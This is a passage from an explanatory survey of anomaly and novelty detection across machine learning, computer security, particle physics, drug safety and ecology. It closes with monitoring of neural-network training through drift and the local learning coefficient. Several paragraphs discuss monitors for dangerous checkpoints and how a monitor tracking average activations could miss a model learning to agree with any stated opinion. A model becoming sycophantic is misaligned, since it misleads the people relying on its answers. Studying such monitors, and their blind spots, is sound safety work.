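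Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, proved that the problem is general. For nearly any way of scoring the points, some invertible change to a single coordinate makes the density equal to the score. Requiring the data to follow a standard distribution, such as a bell curve, doesn't help, because in two or more dimensions an invertible map can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

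Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely choose coordinates to confuse a detector, but point out that data usually arrive after transformations chosen without anomalies in mind, such as the tuning of a camera sensor. They built an image of almost entirely black pixels, with roughly one white pixel in every thousand. A person would pick out the white pixels at once. But the black pixels cover many slightly different shades, which spreads their probability across a volume 1,000 times as large as that of the white pixels, so black and white have the same density. The detector flags neither, only a certain dark grey that a person would hardly notice.

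The solution is to specify a background distribution and score each point by its data density divided by its background density. In the example above, suppose the background is uniform between 0 and 10 on the original scale, with density 0.1. The ratio is then 9.9 at x = 0.01 and 0.5 at x = 3. Moving to the log scale multiplies both densities by x, so the ratios stay the same. However, the analyst has to supply the background, which Le Lan and Dinh call "an explicit guess on how the anomalies should be distributed". They prove their results for continuous data but describe a similar problem with text, where probabilities depend on how a program splits words into units.

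### Open space risk

Labels for several known classes do not remove the need for a reference. A standard classifier assigns every possible input to one of the classes it knows, including inputs far from any training example. In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained to separate dogs from birds and frogs. A flat boundary puts everything on one side into the class "dog", so a raccoon on that side is classified as a dog.

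They measure this fault by the share of the accepted region that lies in open space, meaning far from the known data. Let f(x) be 1 where the classifier accepts an input as a dog and 0 elsewhere, let O be the open space that it accepts, and let S be a large ball containing O and all the dog examples. Open space risk is

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx.

"Toward Open Set Recognition" proposes that a recogniser minimise its open-space risk, R_O, plus a constant times its error on the training data. The paper's method adds a second flat boundary parallel to the first, which reduces the accepted region from half of the space to a slab.

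A two-dimensional example shows how a rejection threshold reduces open space risk. Suppose the dog examples fill a disc of radius 1 inside a larger disc of radius 10. A classifier with a straight boundary through the middle of the larger disc accepts an area of 50π. Only π of that is near the examples, so the open space risk is 98%, and it approaches 100% as the outer disc grows. Adding a rule that rejects anything more than 1.5 from the centre of the dog examples reduces the accepted area to 2.25π and the risk to 56%, however large the outer disc is.

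The bound becomes much less useful in many dimensions. With 1,000 measurements instead of two, a threshold 1% wider than the ball of examples makes the accepted volume about 21,000 times the ball's, so the risk is 99.995%. The risk also changes with the choice of coordinates, because it uses volume as its reference measure. Scheirer and colleagues present the formula as one of several possible definitions, and say that more precise ones would need more assumptions about the unknown classes.

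Many classifiers report a confidence with each answer, and rejecting low-confidence answers is an alternative to a distance threshold. This doesn't necessarily bound the open space. In a simple linear classifier with two classes, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is a scaled distance from the boundary. A typical dog at d = 2 gets 88%, while a strange input at d = 10, far beyond every dog in the training data, gets 99.995%. *Learning and the Unknown*, a survey of the field, states the general point as "uncertain is not unknown". It also argues that adding a class of miscellaneous background examples is not enough. Both approaches have a long history. Ordinary classifiers still reject many unknown inputs, and detectors built on them often do reasonably well on standard benchmarks. The theory of learnability helps explain how these detectors can work even though the general problem is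 impossible.

### When detection can be learned

Fang and colleagues consider an algorithm that is trained only on normal examples and tested on a mixture of normal and out-of-distribution inputs. The share of out-of-distribution inputs, α, is unknown. They call detection learnable over a set of possible situations if, as the number of normal examples grows, the algorithm's error approaches the best achievable error in every situation at a guaranteed rate.

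They proved that detection is not learnable if every situation is possible. One reason is that normal and unknown inputs can overlap. Suppose normal inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and unknown ones between 1 and 3. An input of 1.5 could be either. The best rule accepts it if unknown inputs are less common than normal ones, and rejects it if they are more common. The training data contain no information about how common unknown inputs are, so no algorithm can determine which rule is best.

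Detection can be impossible to learn even without overlap, because any finite sample leaves gaps between the normal examples, and an input in a gap might be an unseen normal case or something new. This is true even for families of classifiers simple enough to guarantee success in ordinary supervised learning, provided they can accept infinitely many different inputs. With fully connected neural networks and no overlap, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

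A developer who only wants to rank changes for follow-up still faces this problem, even though a ranking needs no threshold and does not depend on α. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves similar impossibility results for the AUROC, which scores rankings alone. For example, suppose normal inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and unknown inputs are spread evenly over either the lower half of that range or the upper half. Ranking the correct half as more suspicious gives an AUROC of 0.75, while ranking the wrong half as more suspicious gives 0.25. Every ranking averages exactly 0.5 over the two cases, because an equal mix of the two kinds of unknown input has the same distribution as the normal inputs. Novelty scores can rank well in practice, but only when something restricts where the unknown inputs fall.

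Such restrictions are often reasonable. Fang and colleagues show that detection can succeed when unknown images differ clearly from normal ones in both content and style. When there are only finitely many possible normal distributions, they show that detection can succeed if and only if a single classifier can do nearly as well as possible on the normal data and on every unknown distribution that might accompany them. To check this condition, an analyst needs to know which unknown distributions are possible. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

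Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, obtained more positive results by relaxing the definition of learnability so that the number of examples needed can vary between situations, with no fixed limit. In the table, "bounded" means that the normal region has a known maximum width.

| What the analyst assumes | Learnable if the sample size may vary? | Learnable with a fixed sample size? |
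|---|---|---|
| Normal and unknown inputs never overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if bounded |
| No overlap, and the normal or the unknown inputs have a smooth density | Yes | Yes, if bounded |
| No overlap, and the normal region is convex (it has no dents or holes) | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, a convex normal region, and normal data with a density | Yes | No, even if bounded |

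Garov and Chaudhuri's method considers every situation consistent with the examples and accepts an input only if it could not be an unknown in any of them. If normal and unknown inputs are assumed to be separated by a gap of τ, the method accepts any input within τ of some normal example, so the assumed gap sets the rejection threshold. They suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have properties like this gap.

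All of the assumptions in the table concern shape and distance. Like the directions in Janssen's theorem, none of them describes harm.

### Faults that leave each reading normal

The gap assumption fails for some important faults in physical machines. Banerjee and Gupta (2026), in *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*, define unknown unknowns more narrowly than usual, as situations absent from development and testing that change how a system works without shifting the distribution of its data. Maity, Banerjee and Gupta (2023), in *Detection of Unknown-Unknowns in Human-in-Loop Human-in-Plant Systems*, attribute unknown unknowns to unpredictable human interaction and the strain of regular use.

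"Without shifting the distribution" can refer to the distribution of each sensor's readings or to their joint distribution. Suppose two sensors' readings each follow a standard normal distribution and usually have a correlation of 0.8. If a fault changes the correlation to −0.8 but leaves each sensor's distribution the same, a detector that examines the sensors separately cannot detect the fault, even though the joint distribution has changed. If a fault left the joint distribution of whole recordings unchanged, no method that reads only the recordings could detect it.

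Banerjee and Gupta built eight benchmarks in which the training data contain ordinary anomalies but no unknown unknowns, while the test data contain both. Six are simulations and two use real recordings, according to Paper Notes' summary of the work, *Detection of Unknown Unknowns in Autonomous Systems*. Standard statistical tests found no significant difference between the raw readings during these faults and during normal operation.

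The detector SPIE-AD looks for changes in the equations that govern the readings. It divides the recordings into windows and fits a differential equation with only a few nonzero coefficients to each. It then measures how closely the coefficients of a new window agree with those from normal windows, and raises an alarm if the agreement falls outside an interval calibrated on additional normal data. The calibration controls how often normal windows raise false alarms, but it does not guarantee that the detector will catch a fault.

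Paper Notes gives these results for six of the benchmarks. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faulty readings found, and the maximum is 100.

| Benchmark | F1 of SPIE-AD | F1 of the best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| F8Stuck (simulated aircraft) | 92.0 | 80.3 |
| UAVSimG (simulated drone) | 94.2 | 64.3 |
| UAVEMA (simulated drone) | 96.5 | 36.0 |
| AIDCartridge (simulated insulin delivery) | 91.5 | 13.8 |
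| Medtronic (blocked tube in real drug delivery) | 70.0 | 57.9 |
| Epilepsy (real seizures) | 69.0 | 33.1 |

The shift-based detectors fail unevenly. One does fairly well on F8Stuck, so that fault must have left some trace in the features the detector uses. SPIE-AD scores more than 20 points lower on the real recordings, where noise makes the equations harder to recover, than on the simulations.

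The work also explains why earlier detectors had seemed much better. Many evaluations used "point adjustment", which counts every reading in a faulty stretch as detected if the detector flags any one of them, so a single alarm on the last reading of a 1,000-reading fault counts as 1,000 detections. Many also chose the alarm threshold using the test data and their labels. With both practices, a simple untrained rule that compares the mean, spread and skewness of each window with those of normal data matched or beat the best learned detectors. Without labelled anomalies to set their thresholds, the scores of nearly all the learned detectors fell close to zero. Zabolotnii's miscounted detections had a similar effect on his results, so it is worth checking how a high published score for finding unknown faults was calculated.

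Although SPIE-AD uses no description of any fault, it assumes that a short differential equation governs the system. Physics and physiology make that plausible for aircraft and insulin pumps, but nobody has a comparably short equation for what a language model learns.

### A network that changes in training

These methods can also screen the inputs to a finished language model. To apply them to training, a developer has to treat checkpoints or whole runs as the items and collect normal ones for comparison. "Unknown" then means only that a checkpoint is unlike that collection. A checkpoint that has just learned to write computer code is novel compared with the model it started from, but not compared with twenty earlier runs that learned the same skill. Flattering users would not be novel either if all twenty runs had learned to do it.

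Training is supposed to change a network, unlike a jet engine, which is supposed to stay as it is, so a detector that uses the starting checkpoint as its reference flags every successful run. A known gap between normal and novel would not help, because useful and dangerous skills can both lie beyond it. Earlier runs make a better reference. If a developer has 48 uneventful runs and a new run comes from the same process, the probability that it scores higher than all 48 is 1 in 49, or about 2%, barring ties. Flagging a new run only when it scores higher than all 48 therefore controls false alarms without any description of danger. The 2% rate no longer holds when the developer changes the training data or the size of the model, which is probably when she would most want a warning.

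Drift measurements also depend on the choice of coordinates. Many networks use units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. If such a unit's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by ten and its outgoing weights are divided by ten, the network behaves exactly as before. But the unit's activations are ten times as large, and so is its contribution to the length of a drift vector measured there. Two networks that behave identically throughout training can therefore have different measured drift.

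A danger can also come from familiar features combining in a new way. Suppose a model has one internal feature that is active when the user has stated an opinion and another that is active when the model is about to agree. Each is active on 200 of 400 test prompts. At first the features are independent, so they are active together on about 100 prompts. Training then links them until the model agrees whenever the user has stated an opinion, and both are active on the same 200 prompts. Neither feature is new or active more often, so their average activations may not change. A monitor like that of Nghiem and colleagues, which tracks only averages, could miss the change for the same reason that the separate sensors missed the reversed correlation.

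Tracking pairs of features would reveal a change in how two features relate, but a thousand features form 499,500 pairs, and most of the pairs whose relationship changes during training will have nothing to do with danger. Tracking pairs would also miss some changes. Suppose two independent features are each active half the time, and training makes a third feature active exactly when one of them is active but not both. Every pair among the three still looks independent, so finding this change requires checking triples, and a thousand features form 166,167,000 of those.

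## Fields that run alarms for faults nobody has named

Computer security, particle physics, drug safety and ecology all have methods for finding problems nobody specified in advance. Their experience is evidence of how often such alarms are right and how much work it takes to check them.

### Computer intrusion detection

In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed detecting break-ins by looking for unusual activity. She assumed that exploiting a computer's weaknesses involves using it abnormally. Her model builds a statistical profile of each user's ordinary behaviour, such as how often they log in and how much processor time they use, with no description of any attack. It flags large departures from this profile for a security officer to examine.

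Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calls this approach anomaly detection. The alternative is signature detection, in which experts decide beforehand what activity is undesirable and write patterns that match it. Signatures catch known attacks quickly but have difficulty with new ones; in a large test for the American defence research agency DARPA, the detection rates of signature-based systems fell sharply on new attacks. Anomaly detection might catch these, but most unusual activity on a computer is harmless, and Axelsson calculated how much this matters.

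### The share of alarms that are real

Let I be the event that an intrusion is happening and A the event that the detector raises an alarm. The probability of both is P(I)·P(A|I). An alarm can also occur without an intrusion, with probability P(not I)·P(A|not I). The share of alarms that are real is therefore

P(I|A) = P(I)·P(A|I) / [P(I)·P(A|I) + P(not I)·P(A|not I)],

which is Bayes' rule. Here P(A|I) is the detection rate and P(A|not I) is the false positive rate.

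Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers log a million records a day. Two intrusions occur each day, and each leaves traces in ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of them intrusions. A detector that catches both and flags one harmless event in 100,000 raises about two real alarms and one false alarm a day, so two thirds of its alarms are real. Even with a false positive rate of one in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms for every two real ones, and only 2% of its alarms are real. The detection rate matters much less. If the first detector caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would still be real.

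Dividing the probability of a real alarm by that of a false one gives a simpler form of the rule:

odds that an alarm is real = (odds of an intrusion) × (detection rate / false positive rate).

In this office, the odds that an event is an intrusion are about 1 to 50,000. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector must be 50,000 times as likely to flag an intrusion as a harmless event. Axelsson considered 50% real alarms a generous minimum, because studies of power stations and factories suggested that operators stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time. He found only one rigorous study of anomaly detectors, and the detectors in it had false positive rates at least ten times too high. A few detectors of other kinds came close to what he required.

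The same arithmetic applies to alarms on neural networks. In the held-out runs of Nghiem and colleagues, 217 of 468 checkpoints were dangerous. If a hypothetical monitor caught 90% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of safe ones, 89% of its alarms on those runs would be correct. If only one checkpoint in 1,000 were dangerous, less than 1% of its alarms would be correct. Its AUROC would be the same in both cases, because AUROC does not depend on how common dangerous checkpoints are.

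### The semantic gap

When we apply Bayes' rule, we count every false alarm as the same kind of error. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that detectors for computer networks have a further problem, which they called the semantic gap. A detector can correctly report that some traffic is unusual, but the operator needs to know whether it is an attack. That depends partly on local policy, since a company may ban activity that a university allows. The semantic gap is a practical version of the argument from two judges who receive the same signal.

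The gap also affects detectors that look for named patterns. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Written rules produced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day for a security team of nine. About 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack.

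In most of the other alerts, the rule had matched correctly. Yang and colleagues worked with two of the centre's analysts to find the causes of the alerts since 2020. At least 27% came from failed attacks. Another 49% were "benign triggers", where a rule had correctly matched an event with a legitimate explanation. The largest group, 2.7 million alerts, came from outside security firms testing the centre's defences. Their scans resembled hostile ones, and only someone who knew about the arrangement could dismiss them. Nearly a quarter of the alerts remained unexplained.

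Other security teams report the same pattern. Practitioners interviewed for Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic's *99% False Positives* attributed most false positives to benign triggers. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) attributes them mainly to legitimate work that resembles an attack. A more accurate detector of unusual traffic would not remove these alarms, because the traffic really is unusual.

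Despite the many alerts, four of the 11 successful attacks in the period triggered no relevant network alert, and the centre learned of them from account owners or through other channels. Yang and colleagues scored each machine's daily alerts by how rare their types were, and all three successful attacks they could score had unusually high values. That is a reason to examine rare combinations first, though three attacks are too few to estimate how many attacks this ranking would miss.

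### Has intrusion detection improved?

*How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent anomaly detectors on data from customers of a large technology company. These detectors build a graph of which programs opened which files and network connections, learn what is normal in it, and flag anything else. All five had performed well on standard research data. In the new tests, which included two real attacks, their average AUROC was 0.61 on the one that hijacked cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency and 0.57 on the one that stole information, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

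One detector, Nodlink, did far better, with an AUROC of 0.94 on the information theft, but it flagged about 1,543 harmless processes along with 11 malicious ones, so only 0.7% of its alarms were real. The attacker had broken in before anyone installed a detector, and the logs used as the normal reference already contained the theft. Nodlink still flagged it because malicious activity was rare in the logs. A reference that contains the harm therefore does not always hide it, though a more active attacker might have gone unnoticed.

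Xiao and colleagues also ran the detectors on a computer that was not under attack but whose activity changed every day. Three of the five detectors flagged more than 23% of what they examined. Some alarms came from rare but familiar activity, such as a Windows process that ran more than 2,000 scripts to collect hardware information. Others came from new activity, such as a user downloading many images during an online meeting.

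A conservative threshold can avoid most false alarms, but it can also miss most anomalies. In a small test with 51 anomalies, *From Noise to Signal* (2026) found that a statistical detector raised no false alarms but missed 74.5% of the anomalies. A rule-based detector flagged 4.2% of the normal cases and missed 68.6% of the anomalies.

The clearest recent gains are in how analysts follow up on alarms. Xiao and colleagues grouped similar processes among Nodlink's alarms and treated frequently occurring ones as harmless, which reduced the false positive rate from about 25% to 10%. Analysts could also examine one process from each group, which cut their work by two thirds. However, attacks can also repeat themselves, so the method can dismiss a real attack as harmless. In the cryptocurrency case, Nodlink's 27,329 correct alarms came from only 112 distinct programs, files and connections.

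Language models can now do some of the examination. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 1,247 security alerts, 225 of them from an attack, and let the agents search the surrounding logs. Agents organised in each of five common ways missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. They often treated a search that returned nothing as evidence that the alert was harmless. Asking an agent to check its own work made the results worse. One version corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones.

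Tsegai and colleagues then built a system with three agents. One commits to a decision, another challenges it without sharing the first agent's reasoning, and a third judges between them, requiring stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to human analysts. Its published scores imply that it passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%.

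At the Illinois centre, about one alert in 10,000 relates to a successful attack. If the same error rates held there, fewer than 1% of the alerts passed on would be real, but people would have fewer than 300 alerts to read on a day with 24,000. The error rates may not hold, because almost all the attack alerts in the test came from two kinds of scan in a single scenario. The agents also looked up context that the alerts did not contain, so their success is evidence that better follow-up helps, not that detectors can recognise attacks unaided.

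### A general search in particle physics

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, usually search for a particular kind of particle that a theory predicts. *A strategy for a general search for new phenomena* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2018) instead describes using ATLAS, one of the accelerator's detectors, to search for any departure from the Standard Model, the established theory of particles and their interactions.

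1. Sort the recorded collisions into classes by what came out of them, such as two muons and a jet (a narrow spray of particles).
2. In each class, count the collisions at different values of two quantities, the combined mass of the visible products and a sum of their momenta. Compare the counts with a simulation of the Standard Model.
3. Scan every continuous range of values for an excess or a deficit, and keep the range with the smallest p-value. This is the probability of a deviation at least that large if the Standard Model is correct.
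4. Correct for the number of places searched.
5. If the corrected probability is below 5%, use the range to define a dedicated analysis. Repeat the measurement on the original data with a better estimate of the background, and then test it on new data.

Step 4 matters because looking in enough places will turn up something unlikely by chance. With N independent tests, the probability that at least one p-value falls below p by chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The ATLAS search scanned hundreds of thousands of ranges in 686 classes, but the ranges overlap and share uncertainties in the simulation, so the tests are not independent and counting them does not give N.

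The collaboration instead simulated the whole search many times, using artificial data generated from the Standard Model alone. In about 15% of these simulated experiments, at least one class had a p-value below 1 in 10,000. By the formula, about 1,600 independent tests would give the same probability. A deviation of that size is therefore not enough reason to start a dedicated analysis. The collaboration also used the simulations to set the threshold for starting one.

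In ATLAS data from 2015, the most extreme result for the combined mass was nine collisions where the Standard Model predicted about two. Taken alone, a deviation that large has a probability of 0.3%. But more than half of the simulated experiments contained a deviation at least as extreme somewhere, so ATLAS found nothing that required a dedicated analysis.

A search that finds nothing might be insensitive. To check, the collaboration removed a known process from the Standard Model simulation and tested whether the search would rediscover it. When they left out the joint production of W and Z bosons, the search raised an alarm in about 80% of simulated experiments and in the real data. When they left out the production of top quark pairs with a photon, it raised an alarm in about 70% of simulated experiments and again in the real data. The search therefore detected two real phenomena without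 any description of them, although it relied on the assumption that new phenomena would produce high-momentum particles and a localised deviation in one of the two quantities.

The general search was also less sensitive than a dedicated one. The collaboration estimated that the general search could discover gluinos, hypothetical heavy particles, up to a mass of about 1.1 TeV. A dedicated search with a similar amount of data could reach 1.35 TeV, though for a somewhat different decay.

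Statistical correction cannot replace a check against new data. A dedicated search of the 2015 data found an excess of photon pairs at a mass of about 750 GeV, with a significance of 3.9 standard deviations before correction. The excess did not reappear in the 2016 data.

An alarm can also come from a fault in the reference. ATLAS excluded several classes in which the simulation was unreliable, for example because the detector often mistook jets for electrons. If the simulation is wrong somewhere else, the search may find a deviation unrelated to new physics, which is one reason the dedicated analysis uses a better background estimate.

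Physicists have an advantage over security analysts because any real departure from the Standard Model counts as a discovery. They want to know whether a deviation is real and what causes it. Security analysts must also decide whether a deviation is an attack, and they can't define an attack just by describing what is normal.

### Tree-based scans for drug side effects

Drug regulators also have to search many places at once, because a new vaccine could cause any of thousands of conditions and safety researchers cannot confidently list the likely ones. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* describes a method called the tree-based scan statistic, or TreeScan. Researchers arrange diagnoses in a tree, with specific conditions such as paralytic ileus (a stoppage of the bowel) at the ends of branches and broad groups such as diseases of the digestive system near the trunk. They then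 test every branch for an excess of diagnoses among people who took the drug.

The broad groups let it combine weak evidence. In the simplest version, if researchers expect n cases on a branch and observe c, with c greater than n, the score is the log-likelihood ratio

c·log(c/n) − (c − n).

Suppose four related diagnoses each have nine cases where researchers expected five. Each diagnosis scores 1.3, which is unremarkable, but the branch containing all four has 36 cases against an expected 20 and scores 5.2. If the drug caused only one of the four conditions, the diagnosis for that condition would usually score higher than the branch.

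The method corrects for multiple testing much as the ATLAS search does. Researchers generate many artificial data sets in which the drug has no effect, scan the whole tree in each, and record the highest score. If the highest score in the real data is among the top 5% of these recorded scores, it counts as a signal.

A newer version also searches over time, so researchers do not have to decide beforehand how soon a side effect would appear. *Active surveillance for adverse events of influenza vaccine safety* describes how the method compares different periods after vaccination in the same people, so that lasting differences between people, such as genetic ones, cannot cause an alarm.

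TreeScan leaves the particular harm open, but it starts with a broad category on the ladder of specification: a tree of diagnoses, almost all of which patients want to avoid. Researchers therefore don't have to work out whether an alarm concerns something bad, which an anomaly detector in computer security can't determine. Each alarm is for a named problem, such as an excess of seizures in the week after a vaccination. Medical reviewers still have to determine whether the vaccine caused the excess. For example, people who take a diabetes drug have more eye disease than others because they have diabetes, so researchers often compare a drug with other drugs.

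It is less clear how often the signals turn out to be true side effects. *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance*, a review of 44 studies, counted 10 applications to drug safety and 16 to vaccines. These counts show how widely the method is used, not how accurate it is.

*Safety Surveillance of Pneumococcal Vaccine Using Three Algorithms* judged signals by whether the side effect already appeared in the vaccine's official labelling. By that standard, a previously unknown side effect, the most valuable thing the method could find, counts as a false alarm. The same problem makes any search for the unknown difficult to score.

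### Critical slowing down in ecology

Ecologists have looked for a warning that comes before an abrupt change and works in many different systems. A lake can turn from clear to murky once enough nutrients have washed into it, and the threshold is hard to estimate because it varies between lakes. *Time scale of resilience loss* explains that a system near such a threshold recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which is called critical slowing down. Measurements of the system then vary more, and each resembles the previous one more closely.

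A simple model shows why. Let x_t be the lake's departure from its usual state, let φ be the fraction of a disturbance that remains at the next measurement, and let e_t be a new random disturbance with variance σ²:

x_{t+1} = φ·x_t + e_t.

If the variance of x has settled at V, then V = φ²V + σ², so V = σ²/(1 − φ²). The correlation between successive measurements is φ. As recovery slows and φ rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the variance grows from 1.3σ² to 10.3σ². An ecologist can track the variance and the correlation without knowing where the threshold is or what happens after the system crosses it.

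False alarms can arise in the same model. If storms become twice as strong, σ² quadruples and so does the variance, although the lake recovers as quickly as before. The correlation would not change, so watching both numbers helps. But Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified whole classes of systems that always show the warning signals and never undergo a critical transition.

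The signals also miss real transitions. A single large shock can push a lake across the threshold before its recovery has slowed. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* sorts transitions by whether ecologists should expect slowing down, and concludes that the signals are of limited use on data from real lakes. According to *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions*, initial research on epidemics tested the signals only on synthetic data, and there are many obstacles to using them on real case counts.

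Even a perfect warning would not show whether the change is bad, because the equation contains φ and σ² but no information about the next state. A clear lake about to turn murky recovers more slowly from disturbances, and a murky lake can do the same when it is about to clear because its managers have cut off the nutrients. A disease can also show the same warning signs whether it is about to spread or disappear.

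Reviews of early warning signals tend to use examples in which it is obvious which direction of change is bad. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* mentions the collapse of fisheries, the loss of grazing land and the death of coral reefs. In such cases ecologists already know which state they fear, so they can treat a warning of change as a warning of harm.

### Follow-up in the four fields

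| Field | What people fix in advance | What raises an alarm | Who judges it | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detection by anomaly | A record of normal activity | Activity unlike the record | Security analysts, now sometimes aided by AI agents | On one busy computer with no attack, three of five detectors flagged over 23% of activity |
| General search in physics | The Standard Model, the classes and two quantities | A deviation too large for chance after correction | Physicists, with a dedicated analysis and new data | No alarm in the 2015 data; alarms in 70–80% of simulated tests with a known process removed |
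| Tree-based scan | A tree of diagnoses and a comparison group or period | An excess on any branch after correction | Medical and drug safety experts | 26 applications to drugs and vaccines; their number does not measure accuracy |
| Critical slowing down | The variable to measure and a theory of slow recovery | Rising variance and correlation | Ecologists and managers | Limited use on real lake data, with both false alarms and misses |

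None of these fields provides an example of an alarm for an unnamed fault leading to a correct verdict of danger without separate follow-up. The Illinois centre comes closest to acting without follow-up, because its router automatically handles about 45% of alerts, for example by blocking the address involved. But the router relies on rules for known patterns, so the centre has described the danger in advance.

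When ATLAS ran tests with a process removed from the simulation, the alarms correctly indicated that something was missing, but the collaboration's procedure would still have required a dedicated analysis before anyone announced a discovery. In drug safety, the harm is already specified in the alarm, and follow-up only has to establish the cause.

Following up alarms is practical when there are few of them, and the physicists and drug safety researchers keep the number low by setting a false alarm rate for the entire search. At a 5% rate, 19 out of 20 searches raise no alarms when nothing is wrong. An intrusion detector with a false positive rate of 5% per event would produce about 5,000 false alarms a day in Axelsson's small office. The search-wide rate is stricter, though, and correcting for hundreds of thousands of comparisons hides weak but real effects.

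It also requires a way to generate normal results. ATLAS can simulate the Standard Model as often as its computers allow, and drug safety researchers can generate data in which a drug has no effect. Security analysts have no comparable model of how harmless users will behave, so they save effort after the alarm by grouping duplicates and looking up context. Ecologists studying a lake can do neither, because the lake has only one history and there is no second copy to compare it with.

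A developer can establish a baseline by repeating the training and using the uneventful runs as the reference. If she compares only the highest score in each run, taken over every layer and checkpoint, the false alarm rate applies to the whole search, as it does in physics. The extra runs may be cheap for a small fine-tuning job, but for a company's largest model they would cost far more than the follow-up work they were meant to avoid.

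## Transitions found without labels in ordinary training runs

A baseline of uneventful runs is useful only if we know how much networks change during them. Researchers have tracked several unsupervised signals through ordinary training, with no planted behaviour and no tests for harm. Most of the networks were small, so the researchers could save checkpoints often and examine afterwards what had changed.

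### The local learning coefficient

A network's weights can usually vary a little without making its predictions worse. The local learning coefficient (LLC), a quantity from singular learning theory, measures how much freedom of this kind they have. Let w* be the current weights and ℓ(w) the loss at some nearby weights w. Collect all the nearby weights whose loss is at most ε above ℓ(w*), and call their volume V(ε). As the allowed loss ε falls towards zero, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to

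ε^λ,

and the exponent λ is the LLC. A low LLC means that the volume shrinks slowly.

If a network has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂², the region where the loss is below ε is a disc of area πε. Dividing ε by 100 also divides the area by 100, so the LLC, λ, is 1. If the loss is w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, dividing ε by 100 divides the area by only 10, so λ = ½. The LLC is also ½ if the loss is w₁² and the second weight has no effect. Multiplying any of these losses by five changes the size of the region but not λ. The LLC therefore works like a count of the weights that affect the loss, with each weight whose loss is quadratic contributing ½.

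Nobody can compute this volume directly for a real network. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) estimates the LLC by starting from a checkpoint and taking many small random steps that favour low loss and stay close to the start. The estimate is proportional to the difference between the average loss at the visited weights and the loss at the checkpoint. It requires training data and a loss function, but no list of behaviours. The theory defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, which a network in mid-training has not reached. The estimates were still stable during training, and explaining why is an open problem.

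Singular learning theory also gives a reason to expect sudden changes in λ. An idealised Bayesian learner that has seen n examples settles in the region of weights with the lowest value of nL + λ log n, where L is the loss in that region. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and λ = 30. The learner stays in the first region until n reaches about 20,000, then switches to the second. At the switch, λ triples while the loss falls by only 0.01. Real networks learn by gradient descent, and Hoogland and colleagues use the theory only as an analogy.

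### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues trained a language model with about 3 million weights and estimated its LLC throughout training. They smoothed the resulting curve and placed a boundary wherever it briefly levelled off, which divided the run into five stages. They looked for what had changed in each stage only after setting these boundaries. In the table, a token is a word or part of a word, and an attention head is a component that brings in information from earlier in the text.

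| Stage | Training steps | Change in LLC | What follow-up found |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | +26.4 | The model predicts each token from the one before it |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | +22.5 | It uses the position of tokens and learns common short sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −1.6 | Some heads begin to attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | +8.6 | Induction heads form and complete the circuit |
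| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | +1.8 | Nothing significant |

The follow-up tested each suspected skill separately. The LM1 test compared the model's predictions with counts of adjacent token pairs in the training data, and the match was closest near the end of the stage. The LM2 test zeroed the weights that encode position, which made almost no difference to the loss before the stage began and a growing difference afterwards. The LM3 and LM4 tests fed the model random sequences and measured which earlier tokens each head attended to.

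These tests worked because researchers already knew what to look for. Earlier work had described induction heads in models of this type, and Hoogland and colleagues chose the same design so they could compare results. None of their tests explained LM5, the stage that takes up two thirds of the run. If an unfamiliar danger had formed in that stage, they would have had no test for it.

Follow-up work can sometimes reveal a new mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, describes a later experiment in which Wang and colleagues estimated the LLC of each attention head separately. Without having to specify types of head in advance, they found that heads with similar roles had similar LLC curves, and the analysis led them to a previously undocumented circuit for common token sequences that can have gaps in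 them.

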